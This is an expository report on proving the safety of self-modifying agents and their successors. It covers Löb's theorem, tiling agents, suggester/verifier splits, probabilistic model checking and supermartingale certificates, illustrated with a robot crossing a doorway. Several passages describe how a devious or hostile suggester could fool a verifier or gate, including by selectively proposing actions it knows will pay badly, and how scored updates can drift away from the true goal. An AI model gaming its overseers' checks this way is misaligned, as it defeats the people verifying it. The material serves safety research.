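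The basic workaround is to give the successor a weaker logic. Start with an ordinary theory T₀, such as the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ with the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₁ can then approve a successor that reasons in T₀, and Löb's theorem does not rule this out because the two logics differ. But each successor must use a weaker theory than its parent. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give the example of an agent that starts at T₇. It can rewrite itself seven times, after which it cannot use this argument to justify another change. They do not consider this satisfactory.

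One could try changing the rule of action instead of the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant uses the machine's own logic and reports that it has proved A₀, the condition under which the machine may act. The machine still cannot act, because it has established only that A₀ is provable. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though the outcome of the check is already known. In this case, a designer can easily fix the problem by allowing the machine to act on a proof that A₀ is provable.

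That remedy fails for claims about all cases, which are the ones a parent needs. Take the claim "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". For each n, the system can show that the claim is provable. Either n is not such a code, which a mechanical check confirms, or it is, and the system is inconsistent and proves everything. If the system could pass from "every instance is provable" to "every instance is true", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind.

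Weaver's own proposal adds a new predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The resulting system proves that each of its theorems is assertible, and a designer could let the machine act on assertible sentences. However, the system has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". Weaver did prove that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. This result is reassuring to an outside observer, but the machine cannot use it to gain the general trust that it lacked.

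### The agent that always waits

The obstacle is useful in one respect, because an agent that fully trusted its future reasoning could put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button at some time. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later with the same program. If the agent fully trusts its future reasoning, it can argue that its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that waiting is fine in both cases, so it waits. Its later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

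This is called the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory avoids the paradox because it cannot trust its later self, so its argument for waiting fails and it presses the button. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back, and the intuition that an agent should trust an identical agent is not enough alone to do this.

The most promising repair that Fallenstein and Soares report is an earlier result by Fallenstein. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves the next one sound for statements of a certain form, so an agent can keep rewriting itself forever by moving along the sequence. The statements must have the form "for every ℓ, X holds at ℓ", where a computer can check each single case. If the environment is computable, "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world" fits this form, and so does the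 absence of collisions. "Somebody eventually presses the button" does not fit. The result therefore suits safety requirements better than promises of progress, as do worst-case proofs about robots and traffic.

Fallenstein and Soares show that the obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself whenever it proves that the rewrite is an improvement. The machine has the further problem that it cannot prove any given change is strictly better than its default of carrying on unchanged. This is because it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, and an inconsistent logic might approve the best possible policy by accident. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie many models of agents in economics and computer science, and proposes two replacements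 that avoid it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the obstacle to rule out full certification of a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

### The suggester and the verifier

Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, and tiling agents exploit this by splitting the successor in two. The suggester looks for actions and proofs. It can be a huge learned system that no one understands, because nobody needs to trust it. The verifier is a small program that receives an action together with a proof, checks the proof line by line, and performs the action only if every line is correct. So when the parent reads the successor's program in its first step, it only needs to consider the verifier.

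The split is safe because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. If a malicious suggester withholds proofs, nothing happens, and if it submits invalid ones, the verifier rejects them. It also cannot get a bad action approved by omitting relevant facts, because logical reasoning is monotonic, meaning that new facts never overturn a proven conclusion. If true premises imply that 2 and 6 pay $20, no undisclosed fact about the registers can change that. Probabilistic reasoning lacks this protection because a true but selective report can raise or lower a probability.

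In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that a devious suggester can make any automatic gate misjudge an update, provided the gate always reaches a decision. They construct a candidate program that first runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Moser and colleagues concede that this result is close to a classical one, Rice's theorem, but their construction also shows *which* error a proof-based gate makes. If the gate's logic is sound, it cannot accept the candidate, because it would then have accepted a proof of something false. So it rejects the candidate and misses a real improvement. The tiling agent does not contradict the theorem, since its rule does not guarantee that it will accept every good successor.

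Engineers often decide whether to accept a successor by testing it rather than by proving it safe. Moser and colleagues show that running each of finitely many candidates for a limited time can reliably identify improvements, but only as measured by those limited runs. They then construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one. A chain of tiling agents cannot drift from G in this way, because every step depends on a proof about the same statement G.

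A successor can drift in everything that G leaves out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledge that a proof of G guarantees only G, and that the successor may acquire further goals. A parent that cares only about the registers would approve a successor that also wants to use as much electricity as possible, provided that the successor fills the registers correctly or leaves them alone. When several actions satisfy the rule, the verifier does not rank them, so the suggester determines the choice. The proof preserves only the sentence G from one generation to the next, although the term "tiling" may suggest that the successor inherits the parent's whole character.

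### What the successor learns from its sensors

So far, the parent and successor have reasoned from the same premises, but a useful successor will also make its own observations. Suppose a screen that only the successor will see displays the required sum and product. The successor reads 8 and 12, adds these as premises, and proves that 2 and 6 are correct. The parent could not have proved this in advance because it did not know the numbers. It trusted the successor's conclusions from their shared premises, but this conclusion also depends on a new one. If the new premise were false, the successor could make no error in its proof and still give a wrong answer, which would cost $1,000.

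Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give two repairs. One of them writes the sensor reading into the criterion of action. With s for the statement that the sensor gave a certain reading, the successor must now prove

$$s \rightarrow (b \rightarrow G \vee N),$$

and it may perform the action only if its sensor did give that reading. The proof no longer uses s as a premise, so it stays within the logic that the parent already trusts. The parent then repeats its argument with one more quantifier, for every reading s and every action b. It has approved the successor without knowing either what it will see or what it will do.

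The drawback of this repair is that somebody must decide beforehand what counts as a reading and what a reading implies. "The screen shows 8" does not entail that the required sum is 8 unless the shared premises include a statement that the screen is accurate. The successor also cannot adopt any claim that does not follow logically from its readings and those premises. If it runs a hundred experiments and infers a new law of friction, it cannot use the law in its proofs, because a hundred observations do not logically entail the law.

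The other repair lets the successor hold beliefs of its own. The parent describes the environment as a mathematical object in set theory, where it can define what it means for a sentence to be true of that object. It then proves that everything the successor believes is true of the environment, by showing that the initial beliefs are true, that the sensors add only true sentences, and that the rules of deduction derive only true sentences from true ones. Any conclusion the successor reaches about its action is therefore true, even if the parent could not have derived it and never learns of it.

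This covers much more, but it has two drawbacks. First, the parent needs a stronger theory than its successor, because set theory can define truth for a limited language about the environment but, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, not for all of set theory. If the successor also needs full set theory to approve a successor of its own, the Löbian obstacle returns. Second, the condition "everything the successor believes is true" allows no exceptions. If a camera errs once in a million pictures, the successor can't use its pictures to add "the doorway is empty" to its beliefs. It can add only "the camera reports an empty doorway", which brings back the question of what such a report implies. All real sensors sometimes err, so I don't expect any physical robot to meet the condition strictly.

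### What the environment has to allow

The derivation also depends on the world in which the parent builds its successor. Fallenstein and Soares make this explicit for an agent that maximises expected utility, a numerical score averaged over the possible outcomes. Their agent has a fallback policy, a default action for each observation, which can be as simple as "do nothing". The verifier performs a suggested action only if it has a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback. This condition replaces "the goal or nothing".

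The parent must prove two things about the environment. First, the value of building the successor depends only on what the successor observes and does, apart from a separate term for the chance that this description fails, for instance because something interferes with the machine's internal workings. Second, the successor's fallback is at least as good as the parent's, even after accounting for that chance. If the parent can also trust the successor's logic, it can prove that building the successor is at least as good as taking its own fallback.

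Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, translates the proof into causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent is a point in the graph that turns observations into actions, and it builds a successor by setting what another point does. In the strict version, the parent must prove that the other point will behave as programmed with probability 1. Soares calls this a very strong requirement, since cosmic rays, unexpected failures or other agents could spoil the installation. The relaxed version is

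$$p\,U_{\text{fail}} + (1-p)\,U'_{\text{default}} \ge U_{\text{default}},$$

where p is the probability that the installation fails, U_fail is the expected utility if it does, and the other two terms are the expected utilities of the successor's default and the parent's.

Suppose the parent's default is worth 10, the successor's default is worth 12, and a failed installation is worth 0. The condition becomes 12(1 − p) ≥ 10, so the parent can accept a failure probability p of up to one in six. But if both defaults are worth 10, the condition fails for every p above zero, however good the successor's suggester is. This is because the inequality includes only the value of the successor's default, since the parent hasn't proved that the successor will do better. An agent whose default is always "do nothing" therefore couldn't use this argument to approve any installation that might do damage.

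Soares gives Botworld as an environment that meets even the strict condition. It is a simulated grid on which robots move and build other robots. A robot that knows the rules well enough can prove how its own program, or that of a robot it can build, will run in the next time step. But Botworld has exact rules that its inhabitants can know. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about physical surroundings, but defend it as a natural one for reasoning about source code. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky also granted that nobody can be certain that the paper's puzzles correspond to those of realistic self-modifying AI.

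### The doorway with a successor in charge

Suppose the robot at the doorway hands control to a successor whose program it cannot predict. G is now "the robot gets across without a collision", and N is "the robot stays where it is". The successor may cross only if it has a proof that crossing leads to G or N.

Without a gate there is no such proof, because the robot may slip while someone is in the doorway, so the successor stays put all ten times. The parent could have proved in advance that there would be no collision, but the robot never gets anywhere.

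A sensor reports whether the gate is locked. One of the shared premises is that when the sensor reads "locked", nobody can enter until the robot is through. The successor can then prove that *if* the sensor reads "locked", crossing is safe even if the robot slips. Before it hands over, the parent proves that for every reading and every action, each of the ten attempts ends in a safe crossing or in no crossing. The parent does not need to know how fast the successor will drive or when the gate will be locked. Unlike the worst-case proof with the gate, this proof also covers a controller that nobody has seen yet. It relies on the premise about the sensor, and if that premise is false during a crossing, the proof does not rule out a collision on that crossing.

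If a new controller makes each crossing and each controller builds the next, ten crossings take ten controllers and nine handovers. In the basic scheme, the last controller can reason in T₀ only if the first reasons in T₉. An eleventh crossing would require the first to reason in T₁₀, so someone has to know the number of crossings before the robot sets out. Fallenstein's sequence removes this limit for the claim that no collision has happened up to any given time, but not for the claim that the robot eventually gets across.

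## Combining chance with unknown choices

The worst-case proof and the successor's proof both needed a gate at the doorway because neither used the probability of a slip. A proof that uses this probability can bound the risk without a gate, while still assuming nothing about the person.

### Markov decision processes and schedulers

The standard model for such proofs is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions and a function P. If action a is available in state s, then P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. At each step of a run, someone or something picks an available action, and then the next state is drawn at random according to P.

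The model gives no probabilities for the choice of action. In an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021), a robot on a grid can go east or southeast from a certain square. If it tries to go east, it gets there with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. The model includes those two probabilities but not how often the robot tries to go east.

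A scheduler is a rule that settles the environment's open choices. Like a policy, it may depend on the whole history and may randomise. Once a scheduler settles every choice, only chance remains, so every event has an ordinary probability. Many writers use "scheduler", "policy" and "strategy" interchangeably, since the mathematics is the same whoever makes the choice. This report uses "policy" for the agent's rule and "scheduler" for the environment's.

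The robot at the doorway has no choices of its own. A scheduler for that model decides before each crossing whether anyone is in the doorway. "Always", "only on the third crossing" and "whenever the robot slipped last time" are all schedulers, and so is a person who tosses a coin. The proof must show

$$\text{for every scheduler } \sigma,\quad \Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\varphi) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The worst-case reading survives in the words "for every scheduler", but it now applies only to the open choices. Chance keeps its probabilities.

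### The lowest probability of staying safe

Nobody can try every scheduler, because there are infinitely many. It is enough to find the lowest probability of safety that any of them can produce, and a short recursion does this. Let V_k(s) be the lowest probability of staying safe for k more steps from state s. If s is unsafe, V_k(s) is 0. If s is safe, V_0(s) is 1, and for larger k

$$V_k(s) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

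The sum averages over what chance may do after action a. The minimum then picks the action with the worst average.

For the doorway, let one step be one crossing. If the doorway is empty, the robot gets through whether or not it slips, and the chance of staying safe is V_{k−1}. If someone is there, the robot gets through with probability 0.99 and collides otherwise, so the chance is 0.99 × V_{k−1}. The second number is lower, so V_k = 0.99 × V_{k−1}. Starting from V_0 = 1, ten steps give

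$$V_{10} = 0.99^{10} \approx 0.904.$$

So the robot completes all ten crossings without a collision with probability at least 0.904, whatever the person does. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 schedulers that fix in advance the crossings at which the doorway is occupied, and these alone are not all the possible schedulers. The recursion covers every scheduler with ten comparisons, because the worst choice at each crossing does not depend on how the robot got there. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that for goals such as reaching or avoiding a set of states, there is a scheduler at least as bad as any other whose choices depend only on the current state and are never random.

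### How a model checker finds the number

Programs called probabilistic model checkers automate the calculation. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), an overview of the field, counts PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset among the mature general-purpose tools. The user describes the states, actions and probabilities in a modelling language, then writes a query. In PRISM, a query that begins "Pmin=?" returns the lowest probability over all policies, and one that begins "Pmax=?" returns the highest (*The P operator*, PRISM manual). A user checking safety can ask for either the lowest probability of never colliding or the highest probability of colliding, since the two add up to 1.

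If the number of steps is fixed, the tool runs the recursion that many times. If there is no limit, it looks for values that the recursion leaves unchanged. It can do this by linear programming, or by improving a scheduler step by step until no change makes the result worse for the robot. The most common method is value iteration, which repeats the recursion until the values settle. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that value iteration can need exponentially many rounds in the worst case, but often beats general linear programming software on common benchmarks.

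It is hard to know when to stop value iteration. Suppose that on each crossing the robot has a one-in-ten-million chance of a collision, and the same chance that its owner retires it for good. Sooner or later one of these happens, and both are equally likely, so the probability of an eventual collision is one half. Value iteration starts the estimate at 0, and the first round raises it to one in ten million. A program that stops when the values change by less than a millionth would stop there and report a negligible risk.

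This error is dangerous in a safety proof because the estimate of harm approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early understates the harm. *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) calls such stopping rules formally unsound, and *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports that the problem also affects practical benchmarks. Several methods fix this by also computing an upper bound. Interval iteration runs a second sequence that approaches the answer from above, and stops when the two sequences are close enough. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) first runs the ordinary procedure, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and checks whether the guess is valid. A user who wants a proof should therefore check which method the tool uses.

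Volk and colleagues show how much Storm's precision setting can affect its results, using a 22,469-state model of a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. Storm computes the best possible chance of winning as 0.631 at its default precision of 0.000001, but as 0.582 at a precision of 0.1.

Real systems have far more states than this game, but many of those states are redundant. Volk and colleagues stored the game's 44,954 transitions in a decision diagram with 946 nodes. Merging states that behave identically removed 95% of the states. Even so, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, lists serious scalability problems among the main limits of formal verification.

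### What the lower figure buys

If an independent fair coin flip decides whether the person is present at each crossing, the robot crosses safely with probability ½ × 0.99 + ½ × 1 = 0.995. The probability that all ten crossings are safe is 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.951. The risk of a collision is therefore 4.9%, about half the 9.6% bound proved when the person's presence is left open.

The lower figure, 0.904, holds without any information about the person. It holds even if the doorway is busy at noon and empty at night, if children wait there on purpose, or if the person reacts to everything the robot has done so far. The higher figure holds only if the coin is fair and independent of the slips. Suppose people are in the doorway on half of all crossings, but somebody always hurries over when the wheels start to skid. The doorway is occupied half the time, as the coin model predicts, but every slip now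 ends in a collision, so the true probability of ten safe crossings is 0.904.

Replacing an open choice with a fair coin makes the calculation easier, but Gürtler and Kaminski (2026) warn in *noDice* that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large. If harm requires ten choices in a row to go the wrong way, ten fair coins give it a probability of about one in a thousand, while an opponent who controls the choices can make it certain.

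In the paper's example, a plane is coming in to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. At each time step the vehicle advances with probability 0.5 or 0.75, and which of the two applies is left open. A sensor reports the vehicle's true position 90% of the time and a random position otherwise. After three steps the readings have been "left of the runway", "on it" and "right of it". The program computes that the vehicle is still on the runway with probability at most about 3.6%, whichever probability of advancing applied at each step. The plane's controller can act on that bound without a model of how the driver behaves.

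### The same calculation as a program logic

Dijkstra's weakest precondition, which the worst-case proofs used, has only two possible values in any state, true and false. In the 1980s Dexter Kozen replaced these with numbers so that the logic could handle programs that toss coins, but he dropped the open choice. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan put it back. McIver and Morgan (2020), in *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs*, give the rules for their language, pGCL. For an open choice between two programs A and B,

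$$wp(A \sqcap B,\ f) = \min\big(wp(A,f),\ wp(B,f)\big),$$

and for a coin that selects A with probability p,

$$wp(A \;{}_p\!\oplus B,\ f) = p \cdot wp(A,f) + (1-p)\cdot wp(B,f).$$

If f is 1 in the states where the goal holds and 0 elsewhere, then wp is the program's lowest probability of reaching the goal. If the program contains no coin flips, every value is 0 or 1. The minimum of two such values is 1 only if both are 1, so the first rule reduces to the "and" of the worst-case logic.

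The calculation runs backwards from the end of the program. Each crossing consists of an open choice between "occupied" and "empty", followed by the coin toss for the slip. Let x be the guaranteed probability that the remaining crossings are safe. Before the coin toss, the guaranteed probability is 0.99x if the doorway is occupied and x if it is empty. Before the open choice, it is the minimum of these, 0.99x. This agrees with the recursion for the MDP. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) describes the underlying model of pGCL as essentially a Markov decision process.

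Unlike a model checker, which must compute a separate answer for each number of crossings, the logic can leave that number as a variable n. One proves that a single crossing turns 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ into 0.99ⁿ, and induction then gives the guarantee for every n. Combining open choices with coins can also describe a coin whose bias is only partly known, such as one that shows each side with probability at least a third.

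### Why the order matters

*A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* compares two programs in which an opponent tries to guess the result of a fair coin toss. The programs contain the same two commands in opposite orders. If the opponent guesses before the toss, it is right half the time, whatever method it uses. If it can see the coin first, it is always right. The example shows why a proof must keep track of what the opponent knows when it guesses.

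The two rules give the same answers. Suppose the coin shows heads with probability p, and the system is safe if the guess is wrong. When the opponent chooses last, the minimum applies separately after heads and after tails. It is 0 both times, so the average is 0. When the opponent chooses first, the average comes first in the backward calculation. Guessing heads leaves a probability of 1 − p that the system is safe, and guessing tails leaves p. The guarantee is the smaller of the two. McIver and Morgan work through an equivalent game and note that the opponent gains an advantage unless the coin is fair.

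In general, for outcomes i with probabilities p_i and an opponent's options j,

$$\sum_i p_i \min_j f(i,j)\ \le\ \min_j \sum_i p_i f(i,j).$$

The opponent chooses after seeing the outcome on the left, and before seeing it on the right. An opponent who knows more can do at least as much harm. So if an engineer does not know whether a person will react to a random event, the engineer can safely model the person's choice as coming after it. The resulting bound will be valid, though it may be too pessimistic.

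At the single doorway, both orders give 0.99 per crossing because the person learns nothing useful by waiting to see whether the robot slips. Standing in the way is the worst the person can do if the robot slips, and it makes no difference if the robot doesn't.

### When an agent should toss a coin

Now suppose the robot can choose between two doorways to the same room, and at most one of them can be occupied at a time. If the robot always takes the left one, the worst scheduler puts the person there every time, and the guarantee for ten crossings is still 0.904. Any other fixed sequence of doorways has the same weakness, because the proof must cover a scheduler that puts the person in whichever doorway the robot takes next.

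Suppose instead that the robot tosses a fair coin before each crossing to choose a doorway, and the person picks one without seeing the result. The two then meet with probability one half, however the person picks. Each crossing is safe with probability at least 0.995, and ten are safe with probability at least 0.951. The fair-coin model of the person gave the same figure, but this proof needs no assumption about how often people come, because the robot supplies the coin.

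The benefit depends entirely on keeping the robot's choice of doorway secret. If the robot turns towards its doorway long before it gets there, the person has time to react, and the guarantee drops back to 0.904. The same happens if someone can predict the random number generator.

Randomising does not help an agent that sees the whole state when the rest is chance, because some action has the best average result and mixing it with worse ones can only lower that result. It also does not help in games where the players take turns and see everything. The recursion then takes a maximum at the agent's states and a minimum at the opponent's, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that deterministic strategies are enough for goals such as reaching a target. Randomised strategies become necessary when the players move at the same time. Randomising can also help an agent that cannot tell two states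 apart, such as the one described by Badings and colleagues, which gets stuck without it.

Secrecy also makes the proof harder. The scheduler of an ordinary MDP sees the whole current state, including the result of any coin toss that has already happened. In the two-doorway example, an engineer can avoid this problem by placing the person's choice before the toss in the model. But if the robot has to keep something hidden over many steps, the model must specify what each side can observe, which makes it a partially observable MDP. Volk and colleagues point out that verification of these models is undecidable in general, so tools compute upper and lower bounds instead. They also measure how much hidden information matters in a variant of the orchard game where someone secretly takes fruit before the start. Players who can see the trees win with probability 0.666 at best, and players who cannot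 see them win with probability 0.660.

### Chance and choice in one semantics

Engineers prove properties of large programs by proving properties of the parts and combining the results. This requires a definition of what a part means. For a part with both chance and unknown choices, the natural candidate is a set of probability distributions, one for each way of settling the choices.

Plain sets of probability distributions do not work as the meanings of programs that combine chance with open choices, because a coin toss that the program ignores can enlarge the set when it should not change the meaning. Take a program that makes an open choice between "left" and "right". Its set has two members, "certainly left" and "certainly right". Now let the program toss a fair coin first and ignore the result. An opponent who sees the coin can still go left in both cases or right in both cases, but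 can also go left after heads and right after tails, which adds a third member, "left with probability one half".

The problem is general. Running one part after another requires a rule that turns a probability distribution over sets of distributions into a single set of distributions, while respecting the usual laws for sets and probabilities. Mathematicians call such a rule a distributive law. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* credits Daniele Varacca and Glynn Winskel with proving that there is no suitable way to compose plain sets of distributions.

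Using only convex sets removes the discrepancy. A set of distributions is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. *Monads and Quantitative Equational Theories for Nondeterminism and Probability* (2020) defines the result of a coin toss as the set of all averages formed by taking one distribution from each branch's set and weighting it by that branch's probability. In the example, the program then means "left with any probability from 0 to 1" with or without the idle coin.

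In practice, convexity also means that the opponent may toss biased coins to make a choice. The extra distributions this allows don't change the guaranteed probability, because an average of several probabilities is never lower than the lowest of them.

Convex sets do not solve every problem. The runway calculation also used sensor readings, so it computed the highest probability of harm *given* what the sensor had reported. Gürtler and Kaminski show that when a program conditions on observations like this, one can no longer settle each open choice separately. In their example, a fair coin decides between two branches. The first returns "true" with probability 0.75. The second leaves open a choice between two options. Under option one, an observation succeeds half the time and the result is "true" half the time. Under option two, both probabilities are 0.05. On its own, option one returns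 "true" more often. But in the whole program, given that no observation failed, the probability of "true" is 0.667 with option one and 0.717 with option two. Option two gives the higher probability because its observation usually fails, so almost all the remaining runs come from the first branch, where "true" is more likely.

If "true" stands for harm, a proof that took the worse-looking option at each step would give 0.667 and miss the real worst case. Gürtler and Kaminski therefore translate the whole program into an MDP and search it for the worst scheduler. Their method works only for programs without loops.

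### Certificates for infinitely many states

A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so an accurate model has infinitely many states. If they are divided into a grid with a hundred values for each of four variables (two position coordinates, heading and speed), the grid has a hundred million cells. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that methods that give exact probabilities for such systems need this kind of grid. A supermartingale certificate doesn't need one, but it proves only a bound on the probability.

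The idea is familiar from gambling. Someone who starts with $5, never borrows and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $100. In a safety proof the money becomes a measure of danger W, a function of the state with four properties:

$$W(s) \ge 0 \text{ everywhere}, \qquad W(s_0) \le \gamma \text{ at the start}, \qquad W(s) \ge 1 \text{ if } s \text{ is unsafe},$$

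$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,W(s') \le W(s) \quad\text{for every safe } s \text{ and every available } a.$$

The last condition means that W does not rise on average, whatever the environment chooses. A quantity that does not rise on average is called a supermartingale. If the random outcomes are continuous, an integral replaces the sum.

These properties imply that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most γ. The proof stops each run as soon as it becomes unsafe. The average of W starts at or below γ and never rises, so it is at most γ after any number of steps. W is at least 1 on the runs that have become unsafe and at least 0 on the others, so the share of unsafe runs is also at most γ. Because this bound holds after any number of steps, it holds for the whole future.

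For the robot with k crossings left, a candidate certificate is W = 0.01k, with W = 1 after a collision. If the doorway is empty, W falls by 0.01. If it is occupied, the average of W after the crossing is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01(k − 1), which is at most 0.01k for every k ≥ 1. W starts at 0.1, so the risk is at most 10%. This bound is less than half a percentage point above the exact worst case of 9.6%, and it takes two lines to check. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes the general relation, in which a certificate for reaching a goal while avoiding harm gives a conservative lower bound on the value the exact recursion would produce.

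A certificate can also cover unlimited crossings if the risk shrinks fast enough. Suppose the robot learns the floor, so that its chance of slipping is 0.01 on the first crossing and halves with each crossing after that. Let W be twice the chance of a slip on the next crossing. W starts at 0.02 and does not rise on average, even if someone is always in the doorway, so the robot can cross forever with a total risk of at most 2%. If the chance of a slip stays at 0.01, no useful certificate can cover unlimited crossings, because the robot will eventually collide with a person who is always in the doorway.

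Finding W is the hard part, as finding the invariant was for the train. For systems whose equations are polynomials, sum-of-squares programming can search for a polynomial W automatically. Neural networks remove the restriction to polynomials. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses them for systems that move continuously under random disturbance. Its method takes a controller, a set of starting states, an unsafe set, a goal set and a required probability, and trains a network to act as the certificate. The certificate's scale differs from the one above. If the network's value is at least β throughout the unsafe set and the other conditions hold, the system reaches the goal before it reaches an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β. Certifying 99% therefore requires a value of at least 100 throughout the unsafe set, and certifying 99.9% requires at least 1,000.

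The study's method learns controllers as well as certificates because existing controllers, especially those built from deep networks, often do not reach the goal safely with high enough probability. No certificate can exist for such a controller, so designers retrain it and try again without clear guidance on what to improve.

A proof requires the conditions to hold at every state, not only at the states sampled in training. One way to check this is to split the space into small boxes and bound the network's output on each. The number of boxes, like the number of grid cells, multiplies with each added variable, so a certificate that is easy to train may still take a great deal of computation to verify.

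When a robot bumps into a door frame, its speed jumps by a somewhat unpredictable amount. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* finds that earlier certificates covered jumps that arrive at random times or that the controller triggers, but not jumps that are forced by contact and have random results. This was a large gap for robots that work among people and furniture.

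### "Never", "with probability zero" and "with probability at most p"

In a finite MDP, proving that collisions have probability zero under every scheduler is equivalent to proving the worst-case claim that no run contains a collision. If some run contains a collision, it reaches it after finitely many steps. Under a scheduler that makes the same choices as that run, the probability of those steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive.

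Worst-case and probabilistic proofs can differ in what they show about whether an event eventually happens. Suppose a gate unlocks each minute with probability one half, independently of earlier minutes. A run on which it stays locked forever is possible, so a worst-case proof cannot show that the robot gets through. But that run has probability zero, so a proof that uses the probabilities can show that the gate eventually unlocks with probability 1. A worst-case proof would have to assume that the gate eventually unlocks. If the delay instead depends on an unknown choice, such as how long a person stands in the doorway, a probabilistic proof also has to assume that the delay ends.

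An event can also have probability zero without being impossible when a random value can be any real number in a range. For example, if a robot's stopping point follows a continuous distribution, the probability that it stops exactly one metre from the wall is zero, although it could stop there.

"With probability at most p" is a different kind of claim because it permits some harm, and more harm as use increases. The guaranteed probability of no collision is 0.904 for one robot making ten crossings, but only about 0.37 for a hundred crossings. If a thousand robots each make ten crossings, the proof is compatible with about 96 of them hitting someone.

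A probabilistic bound is also harder to refute than a guarantee that the robot never collides, which a single collision in a test disproves. McIver and Morgan point out that even a correct probabilistic system will almost inevitably produce odd runs, so finding an error takes many runs and a statistical analysis. A collision on the robot's first day would be bad luck but would not contradict the proven bound.

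## Why probabilistic trust in a successor is harder than logical trust

At a doorway without a gate, a successor that must prove "the goal or nothing" before acting never moves, because the robot might slip while someone is there. Yet each crossing is safe with probability at least 0.99 whatever the person does, and many designers would accept that risk. They could instead let the successor act once it has proved that an action achieves G with probability above 0.9, or that the action's expected payoff is above some threshold. The parent would then try to approve the successor as before, without knowing which action it will choose.

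The argument for logical trust does not extend to probabilistic trust, because it relies on logical reasoning being monotonic, meaning that nothing the successor learns can overturn a proof.

Suppose a hospital robot's premises prove that a certain route leads to the ward. If a broken lift blocks the route, one of the premises was false. Now suppose the premises prove only that the route leads to the ward with probability 0.95. News of a broken lift can reduce that probability to zero while every premise remains true. 0.95 is still correct as an average over all days, but the robot now needs the probability for days when the lift is broken. If the lift is broken no more than 5% of the time, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

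An agent can reasonably change its estimates when it learns something. This becomes a difficulty when a parent agent hands over to a successor, because the successor will know things that the parent did not know when approving it.

### A coin the verifier cannot see

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show the problem with a coin in their 2013 paper on tiling agents. An action pays $50 if a fair coin landed heads and $10 if it landed tails. The verifier, the small trusted program that checks proposals, accepts any action with an expected value above $20. This action is worth ½ × 50 + ½ × 10 = $30 on average, so it passes. (The paper gives the average as $25, a slip that does not affect its conclusion.)

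But the suggester, the untrusted part that proposes actions, has seen the coin and proposes the action only on tails. The action therefore pays $10 every time the successor performs it. The verifier's arithmetic was right, but it didn't account for the proposal being evidence about the coin.

In the purely logical scheme, a malicious suggester can withhold proofs, but then nothing happens. In the probabilistic scheme, if it withholds its proposal when the coin lands heads, the remaining proposals are bad ones.

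Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not apply a worst-case proof to this example, but requiring one would rule out the action. The proof would have to cover anything the suggester may know, and the worst case is a payoff of $10. This requirement is very restrictive, since it would also rule out an action that pays $50 in 999 cases out of a thousand and $10 in the other.

Suppose the successor has a second option, which always pays $25. The verifier approves both actions, because their expected values, $30 and $25, exceed the threshold of $20. If the suggester knows how the coin landed and wants what the parent wants, it proposes the first action on heads and the second on tails, and earns $37.50 on average. A hostile suggester does the reverse and averages $17.50, which is below the threshold even though the verifier approved every action. So a parent that relies on expected values needs to know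 something about how the successor chooses among the approved actions, which the split between suggester and verifier was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Treating observed facts as certain

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer a partial repair. They divide the world into a nearly deterministic part, which includes what the successor observes and does, and a probabilistic part. The parent reasons about the first part in logic. Two axioms then connect it to the probabilities:

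$$s \rightarrow P(s) = 1, \qquad b \rightarrow P(b) = 1.$$

As before, s is a sensor reading and b is an action of the successor. Observed facts and actions that the successor performs have probability 1.
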